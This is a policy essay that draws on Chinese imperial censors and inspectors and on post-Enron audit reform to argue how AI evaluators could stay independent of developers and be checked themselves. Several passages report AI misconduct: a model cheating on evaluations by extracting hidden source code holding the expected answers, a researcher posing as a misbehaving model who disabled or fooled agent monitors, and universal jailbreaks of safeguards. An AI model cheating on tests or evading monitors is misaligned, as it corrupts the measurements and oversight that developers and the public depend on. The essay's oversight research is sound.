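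By long custom, censors could also make accusations based on rumour and keep their informants' names secret. This protected people who would have suffered for talking, and it let censors report suspected wrongdoing before they had proof. But it also let court factions damage a rival's career with a charge that nobody had to prove. By the early seventeenth century, rival groups of officials were impeaching each other constantly.

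The right to address the emperor did not guarantee that he would hear the message. In 1624 Yang Lian, one of the heads of the Censorate, accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian, who dominated the court, of 24 crimes. According to the official *History of the Ming*, the emperor had a eunuch allied with Wei read the accusation aloud, and the eunuch skipped the most important passages. The emperor rebuked Yang. The next year Wei's men arrested Yang on a false charge of bribery and tortured him, and he died in prison.

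The Qing emperors bypassed such intermediaries. Ordinary memorials passed through offices in Beijing, where clerks copied them and the people criticised in them could find out. From the 1690s, the Kangxi emperor let selected officials send him sealed palace memorials instead. He opened these himself, wrote his comments in red ink and returned them to the sender. The Yongzheng emperor let many more officials send them, so he could compare several accounts of the same province. He also used them to work out his salary reform with provincial governors.

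The letters brought the emperor faster and franker news, but they were unfair to the people they described, who often could not correct an accusation because they could not see it. They also protected writers from everyone except the emperor. He could be just as hard on a censor who spoke openly. In 1726 the censor Xie Jishi accused the governor of Henan, a favourite of the emperor, of serious misconduct. The emperor decided that Xie was acting for a faction and exiled him to an army post on the north-western frontier.

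An AI evaluator who reports privately to a developer's board could have the same problem as Xie if the directors admire the executive who approved the release. Letting evaluators rely on rumour, as the censors could, would also be a poor model for AI audits. But OpenAI's rule that Apollo may not publish what employees say in interviews without confirmation is too restrictive. It would be better to let an evaluator publish an employee's account, clearly labelled as unconfirmed, alongside the company's answer.

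### What METR has told readers about its own reports

METR published its Frontier Risk Report, covering February to March 2026, on 19 May. Each of the four companies first received a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of the announcement. They had no right to approve the public report. This division is reasonable because a company controls its own secrets but not what the evaluator concludes from them. The company still has some influence, because people can more easily dismiss a conclusion if they can't see the evidence for it.

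METR was able to publish at least one finding embarrassing to a developer. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also reported, more reassuringly, that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they could read a model's reasoning. Current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same.

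This shows that Anthropic did not use its control over private evidence to hide every weakness. It can't show what the other companies withheld, or how much information readers lost through METR's own concessions. For instance, METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help to a customer choosing between two of them.

METR got worse terms the following month, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, as well as a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to questions about risk. But OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, as METR (2026) warned at the start of it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk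 that depended on non-public information. METR was right to tell readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because nobody knows whether OpenAI would honor an informal understanding if a finding threatened a launch.

The same evaluation shows why it matters who writes the summary. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it ignored those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer writing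 a one-line summary could report only the figure it preferred and leave out the warning.

Some testers' work reaches the public only through the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many requests. It does not name the organisations in its account of their work or give the number of jailbreaks they found, but it states that OpenAI mitigated all their findings before launch. This may well be true, but without names, readers can't ask the testers whether the fixes worked or whether they would have described the results the same way.

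The next passage of the same document, by contrast, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones. A developer's summary can therefore include bad news. In this case, however, the tester is a named government body that could publicly object if OpenAI misrepresented its work.

Evaluators can also publish under their own names. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. SecureBio says it kept control of its methods, but doesn't say in its summary whether OpenAI had to approve the text.

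| Evaluation | Access disclosed | Developer's control over the text | Omissions or disagreements disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Each company approved the use of its private evidence | METR left out some unflattering claims; companies could leave unannounced |
| METR, review of Anthropic's automated-research section | Private supplement and correspondence | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; METR called the evidence inadequate |
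| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, version without safeguards, raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR made no changes to its conclusions |
| Four private testers, in OpenAI's system card | Details of how the safeguards responded | OpenAI wrote the account | None; OpenAI says it mitigated every finding |

Evaluators have the most freedom when they don't need the developer's cooperation. METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations of particular models, and 12 of them came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR needed no approval for those reports, but it couldn't see what went on inside the companies.

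### Why developers want to see the draft

Developers have good reasons to read a report before the public does. A detailed account of a jailbreak would let criminals repeat it. In a piece summarised by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold details of jailbreaks. It would also keep some test material private, because future models might learn the answers in training.

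Trade secrets are the second reason. An evaluator may see how a company trains its models, and rivals will read the report closely. METR's internal confidentiality rules reduce the risk of a leak in conversation, but they can't prevent one if the published text contains the secret. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check the report for trade secrets.

Evaluators also make mistakes, and the developer may be the only one who can spot them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which a tenfold increase in the model's computing budget improved its performance by up to 59%. An evaluator using the smaller budget would have underestimated what the model could do. A developer's corrections are not always self-serving, since pointing out this mistake would make its own product look more dangerous.

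These reasons justify letting a developer read the draft, comment on it and remove certain details, but not letting the developer stop the evaluator from publishing a conclusion.

### A contract term both sides could accept

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow redactions for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. A contract could turn this into a procedure:

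- The developer has 15 working days to request redactions, each on one of those five grounds, and to point out errors of fact. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator may publish.
- The evaluator decides whether to accept a factual correction. If it refuses, it prints the developer's objection in the report.
- The developer can't remove a conclusion, the evaluator's description of its access, or the terms of the contract that affect publication.
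- If they disagree about a redaction, a person whom both sides chose before the work began decides within five working days. The report shows where each redaction is and gives the ground for it.
- The developer's board receives the full text when the developer does, as does a regulator where one has authority. The evaluator may report an urgent danger to either of them at any time.
- If the developer quotes or summarises the report, it must include the evaluator's own summary in full.

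In the invented case, the tester got past a pathogen safeguard in about one attempt in ten. Under this term, the developer could remove her method from the report, and perhaps keep it secret for the 90 days that security researchers often allow for fixing software flaws. It could also add that a separate system monitors accounts. But the hospital would still read that the safeguard failed about one time in ten.

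The main practical difficulty is finding someone to settle disputes who understands the material and has no stake in the outcome. When a developer publishes its own risk report, an evaluator who sees the unredacted version can do part of this job by giving readers an outside opinion on whether the missing passages matter. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also saw an unredacted version of the next such report and discussed the redactions in its review.

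The contract should also stop the developer from suing over findings the evaluator reached in good faith. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin a non-profit with only a few million dollars, so the threat of one may be enough to make the evaluator soften its report. The developer should keep the right to sue over a deliberate leak of its secrets. But a contract protects only the people who sign it, and someone who tests a public chatbot has usually agreed only to the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legislators and developers to create "safe harbors", legal protection for good-faith testing by people who follow established good practice.

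An auditor's funding must also continue after a bad report. A common fund would help, but the one proposed in Tech Policy Press would start under the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the companies being assessed. With an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees, a developer could threaten to withdraw access and free computing instead. The contract should guarantee both until the report is published, and for long enough afterwards to check whether the developer has corrected the faults.

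## Inspecting the auditors and punishing false reports

A contract like this protects an honest evaluator from the developer, but it does nothing about one who skips some of the tests or misreports the results. Somebody has to check the auditor's work, and that person may need checking too. Chinese governments developed such checks over two thousand years. American accountants mostly checked each other until 2002, when a scandal destroyed one of their largest firms.

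### Mistakes and deliberate lies

The state of Qin, which unified China in 221 BC, fined officials for errors in their accounts according to the size of the error. Yates notes that the overseer of an office got a reprimand for an error of less than 220 cash. He owed the state a shield for an error of up to 2,200 cash and a suit of armour for anything larger.

The penalty for a wrong sentence depended on the official's intent. Legal questions and answers from a Qin tomb at Shuihudi describe a thief whose haul was worth more than 660 cash when officers caught him. The officials did not value it until the trial, when it was worth only 110, so they gave him a much lighter sentence than he deserved. According to the answer, they were guilty of a mistaken punishment, or of the graver offence of "not being upright" if they had delayed on purpose.

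The Han dynasty, which followed, kept this distinction. In the early second century BC, the penalty for an official who deliberately let a prisoner go in a capital case was to lose his left foot and become a convict labourer (Barbieri-Low and Yates, 2015, *Types of Punishments and Associated Crimes in the Zhangjiashan Legal Texts*).

Early Han law punished giving or taking a bribe to bend the law as a theft of the same value. The punishment was shaving and bond service for 110 to 219 cash, hard labour building walls for 220 to 660, and the same labour plus a facial tattoo above 660. The seventh-century Tang code added a separate scale for officials who took money but still decided the case correctly. They faced exile with hard labour at thirty bolts of silk, while officials who bent the law faced strangulation at fifteen. An auditor who takes a secret payment but writes an accurate report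 has also done wrong, because nobody can trust the next report.

Scaling the penalty to the size of the bribe is easy, but a small bribe can buy a very harmful lie. Han lawmakers addressed this by imposing the heavier penalty when the official's act was itself worse than the theft. Because these texts are laws, they are better evidence of what the government wanted than of how often it caught anyone.

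### Reviewing sentences and touring the provinces

Late imperial governments relied more on routine review. Will (2012) explains in *Adjudicating Grievances and Educating the Populace* that higher courts reviewed every sentence of penal servitude or worse, and some cases went as far as the emperor. The magistrate only proposed these sentences, and his superiors could send the case back for a new investigation. If the case called for nothing worse than a beating, his decision was final unless somebody appealed.

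Qing magistrates had some control over which of their cases their superiors examined closely, because cases recorded as minor received less scrutiny. Magistrates faced penalties for unsolved robberies, and some recorded robberies as ordinary thefts, a practice common enough to have a name, "concealing robbery". The higher courts also worked largely from the file the magistrate had prepared, so they were better at finding contradictions than at finding facts he had left out. An AI oversight body would have both problems if it rechecked only the findings an evaluator had marked severe. It should also recheck a random sample of those marked minor.

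The Ming government sent a censor to tour each province for a year, inspecting prisons and accounts in person and hearing complaints. The short stay gave him little time to make friends. If he took a bribe, he faced a punishment two degrees heavier than another official would.

Neither precaution helped when the people running the inspections belonged to a faction. Every six years, the heads of the Ministry of Personnel and the Censorate assessed the Ming court's officials in the capital. In 1617 opponents of the Donglin group, a circle of reform-minded scholars, controlled the assessment and used it to remove Donglin supporters. In 1623 a Donglin leader headed the Censorate, and his side removed its opponents, though the formal standards had hardly changed since 1617. If the allies of one developer or one president could fill the board of an AI oversight body, evaluators might lose their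 licences in much the same way.

### How the Han inspectors became rulers

The Han dynasty's regional inspectors are the best-known Chinese example of inspectors who escaped control. According to Loewe, Emperor Wu appointed thirteen of them in 106 BC to find out how well officials governed and how corrupt or oppressive they were. They mainly examined the administrators of commanderies, districts made up of several counties. The state expressed rank as a salary in *shi*, a measure of grain, and inspectors ranked at only 600 *shi*, while administrators ranked at 2,000.

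An imperial edict limited the inspectors to six matters. The first was whether great local families were taking more land than the law allowed and bullying the weak. The rest concerned the administrators:

- ignoring edicts and extorting money from the people
- cruel or careless judgements
- unfair appointments
- sons who traded on their father's position
- taking bribes from powerful families and colluding with them

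Inspectors had to keep to the matters on their list. Late in the first century BC the court dismissed Bao Xuan, an inspector with a grander title, partly because he had looked into other matters and heard lawsuits that belonged to the administrators.

An inspector could report an administrator but not punish him. According to de Crespigny's *An Outline of the Local Administration of the Later Han Empire*, administrators could dispute an inspector's authority and often defied it. In 8 BC the court raised the inspectors' rank to 2,000 *shi* and called them governors, after ministers objected that junior men should not supervise senior ones. Three years later the minister Zhu Bo argued for the old system. He wrote that a junior inspector could win a large promotion by doing the job well, while a governor of ordinary ability would only protect the position he had. The court agreed and brought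 back the inspectors, replaced them with governors again in 1 BC, and restored the inspectors in AD 42.

Zhu Bo's argument is good because someone early in a career has less to lose by offending a powerful person, provided that somebody else will reward them for it. Many AI evaluators are also small and junior compared with the companies they examine, but the best-paid promotion open to their staff is often a job at a developer.

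The restored inspectors faced fewer checks. The official *History of the Later Han* records that ministers' staff used to verify an inspector's accusation before the emperor dismissed an administrator. Emperor Guangwu, who reigned from 25 to 57, ended this verification, and the official Zhu Fu protested that the change gave inspectors too much power. Inspectors also stopped travelling to the capital each year to report in person.

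Inspectors also gained soldiers. An administrator could not act outside his own commandery, so when bandits were too strong for one commandery, the inspector could raise troops across the province and lead them. *The Administrative Structure of Later Han*, in A Biographical Dictionary of Later Han to the Three Kingdoms, describes this as an exception to the rule that inspectors only reported. The exception was sensible, but inspectors used it more and more as disorder became common in the second century.

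In 142 the court sent eight special commissioners to review the provinces. The youngest, Zhang Gang, buried his carriage wheels outside the capital and refused to go further. He said there was no point in chasing foxes while wolves blocked the road, and he accused the emperor's brother-in-law, who dominated the government. The commission had little success.

In 188, four years after a huge rebellion, a minister called Liu Yan proposed replacing the weak inspectors with governors chosen from the highest officials. The court appointed three, including Liu Yan himself. He took over Yi province in the south-west, ruled it more or less as his own and left it to his son. Other governors and inspectors also built up private armies. Uematsu (2008), in a Japanese study of how inspectors became administrators, points out that warlords organised themselves by commandery when the dynasty broke down in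 the first century, but by province at its end. In 220 the last Han emperor gave up his throne.

After a rebellion and a massacre at court in 189, anyone with an army would have been dangerous, so the fall of the Han dynasty can't be blamed on inspection. But by then the inspectors had become the officials who most needed inspecting, and nobody could inspect them. Keeping inspection separate from administration would have slowed this change. Likewise, an AI evaluator that starts operating a developer's monitoring system should stop auditing that system, even if it took on the job in an emergency and at everyone's request.

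### What happened after Enron

Before Enron collapsed in December 2001, American accountants ran their own review system, in which the large firms examined each other's procedures every three years. In about 25 years, no large firm had failed a review. Weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that Deloitte had reviewed the firm and found its quality controls adequate. Each large firm had a reason to be lenient because it knew a rival would soon review its own work. The board that supervised these reviews also depended on the profession for money, and in 2000 the profession refused for a time to pay for extra reviews that the SEC had requested.

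Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and Andersen gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. By then almost all of the firm's 28,000 American employees had gone, though most of them had never worked on Enron.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Exactly two of its five members must be accountants by training. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding.

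The best evidence that inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board help comes from a 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux. He compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors were off limits because their countries refused to let inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment like the one in Gujarat.

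China, the most important of those countries, let the inspectors in only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors first examined eight audits by two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and found serious faults in seven.

The board's own figures are harder to interpret. Across all firms, it found serious faults in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. A serious fault means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the client's accounts were false. The board picks most audits because they look risky, so the rate could change because the selection changed. The 2002 law also restricted consulting and made executives certify their accounts, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement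 since then came from inspections.

Inspectors' reports may also be less useful to clients than one would expect. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that audit firms' market shares did not change in response to the board's reports. The reports give no overall grade, and the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The secrecy gives firms a strong reason to act, but it leaves clients with less information.

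The board has also had trouble with its own staff. After doing badly in inspections, KPMG hired one of the board's inspectors in 2015, and he brought confidential information with him. Another board employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, then leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG partners improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. Waiting periods for job moves therefore need to cover the people who inspect auditors, and as few of those people as possible should know in advance which audits they will examine.

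### Who could inspect AI auditors

No comparable body exists for AI, though California's register could do part of the job. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. It would license auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their licences, and a government would approve its standards. Much of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Sharing this power would make it harder for any one government to use the body against its enemies, though governments that disagree about AI might struggle to appoint anyone.

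Private schemes have already started. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company, in which assessors conduct an ordinary examination of a company's controls and run technical tests on its AI agents every quarter. Quarterly tests are a good way to notice that a product has changed, but they are a much weaker check on the assessor if the same assessor repeats them.

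Licensing, inspecting and retesting could be split between organisations. A state could issue the licence, an independent board could read the files, and a government institute or a second evaluator could repeat some of the tests. UK AISI would be an obvious candidate for this last role.

Suppose the second tester repeats a fifth of an evaluator's tests, chosen at random after the report is finished. If the evaluator made up one result, the sample has a 20% chance of including it. If the evaluator made up three, the chance of including at least one is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). For the hypothetical auditor who weighed silence against honesty, a 10% chance of detection was enough to make honesty the cheaper choice. The second tester would therefore not need to repeat every test, provided that a repeat test would expose the lie and the auditor could pay the penalty.

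Publishing each evaluator's error rate is less straightforward because there are so few audits. If inspectors found serious faults in two of an evaluator's eight audits, its error rate would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 65%. A ranking based on such figures would mostly reflect luck. Until there are enough audits to compare evaluators, it would be fairer to publish the individual faults with the evaluator's reply.

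Some of this can begin before any law passes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, donors and insurers pay for research into audit quality, such as how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Two evaluators could separately grade a developer using the file from a completed audit. If they often disagreed, the problem would probably be the standards rather than anyone's honesty.

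### Repeating an AI test

An AI audit can be harder to recheck than a pollution audit in Gujarat, where a second inspector could put a probe in the same chimney. An AI developer may change the model's filters the day after the evaluation and may have retired the model by the time anyone questions the report. The evaluator may have lost access when its contract ended, and the oversight body may never have had access.

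Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose one tester gets past a safeguard in 10 of 100 attempts and a second tester gets past it in 16. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so nobody should accuse the first tester of false reporting on that basis. If the first tester had reported no successes in 100 attempts, chance alone would very rarely produce the gap. Results also depend on skill, since a better hacker will find more ways past the safeguard. The second tester should therefore repeat the first tester's exact method before trying a new one.

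Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for someone else to repeat the work. For a frontier model, that would require several kinds of record:

| Record | Who keeps it | What a second auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint of the model, its filters and its standing instructions | Developer and auditor | Whether the repeat test uses the same system |
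| Every question and answer, including abandoned attempts | Auditor | Whether the reported failure rate is correct |
| Server logs of the auditor's account | Developer | Whether the auditor ran the tests at all |
| The test plan, dated before work began | A third party | Whether the auditor dropped tests with awkward results |
| Interview notes and reasons for each judgement | Auditor | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

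A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Matching fingerprints prove that two testers used the same model, but a fingerprint can't restore a model that the developer has deleted. The contract should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version, with its filters, for at least a year and give the second tester access to it. Storing a model costs little compared with training it. The main expense is computing power for the repeat tests, which the parties can agree on in advance.

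If the model is no longer available, a second auditor can still regrade a random sample of the saved answers. This would catch an evaluator who had counted harmful answers as harmless. It would not reveal that an evaluator had invented the answers, but checking the server logs probably would, since an evaluator who claims 2,000 attempts should have left 2,000 entries.

Interviews are harder to repeat. An engineer who has already seen the report may answer more carefully the second time, or may have left the company. When Han administrators took over a commandery, they had to report on their predecessors' conduct. Incoming evaluators could similarly re-examine part of the last audit, since they have access to the same people and no reason to defend somebody else's work. They could also make their own results look better by exaggerating old faults, so the previous evaluator should be able to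 reply.

### Whether public tests can do the job

Public tests of released models could also serve as back-checks, and they don't require the developer's permission. For example, a security firm could run the same 25 scenarios on every leading developer's AI agents and publish a tracker of how often each agent cheats.

Such a tracker would help flag audit reports that may be false. If an auditor reported that a model hardly ever cheated, but the tracker recorded cheating in half of the same model's runs, the oversight body would have good reason to ask for the auditor's records.

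But a different result would not prove that either tester was wrong. If an auditor found frequent cheating in one model and the tracker found hardly any in its successor, the developer might have fixed the problem in between, or the two sets of tasks might have given the models different incentives to cheat. With only 25 scenarios, a test could also miss a situation in which a model cheats constantly. Developers can also train their models to behave well in scenarios like those in a public test.

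A public tracker also can't check an auditor's work on internal procedures or unreleased models. If the firm running the tracker sells services to developers, it should publish its own ties to them too. For these reasons, a tracker is better for choosing which audits to inspect than for replacing inspections.

### Penalties that small evaluators can survive

If a hospital relies on a false report and patients are harmed, it seems fair for the auditor to pay something. But the damage could be thousands of times larger than the fee. An evaluator that charges $500,000 for an audit and faces a 1% chance of a $100 million claim has an expected loss of $1 million, twice its fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors in this position may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

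Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 law made the rules stricter. These firms had been worse auditors on average, and their former clients seem to have got better audits afterwards. Stricter rules can therefore improve a profession by driving out weaker firms. But American companies had hundreds of other audit firms to choose from. Few groups can test a frontier model for biological risks, and if three of them stopped, developers might have nobody qualified to hire.

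Auditors are also harder to punish when there are few of them. After Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, American prosecutors had good reason to avoid destroying another. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial if it reformed. A government that relied on two or three AI evaluators would find it just as hard to close one down.

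Rules on evaluators' liability could start from the Qin distinction between a mistake and a deliberate lie. An evaluator who followed a recognised method, kept the records and still missed a fault should face a limited claim. Germany caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence at €16 million in the audit of a listed company, with no cap if the auditor acted deliberately. A cap of five times the fee would reduce the expected loss in the example from $1 million to $25,000, which an evaluator could insure against or add to its price. The developer should remain liable for the rest, so that the injured patients can claim it from someone.

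The penalty for an evaluator who invents results or hides a known fault should have no cap. Since a small non-profit may not have the money to pay, the penalty also has to reach the people responsible, who could lose their right to work on audits for some years. Withdrawing the organisation's licence is a serious threat if it has several clients to lose, but a weaker one if it depends on a single developer, because it may have written the false report to keep that client.

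Penalties for a false report should not fall only on the person who signed it. A developer that gave the auditor false records should pay for the repeat audit and also face a penalty. Han law similarly punished both the official who took a bribe and the person who paid it. A junior tester who reports that a colleague invented results should keep their job and licence, even if the tester helped with the first few false entries.
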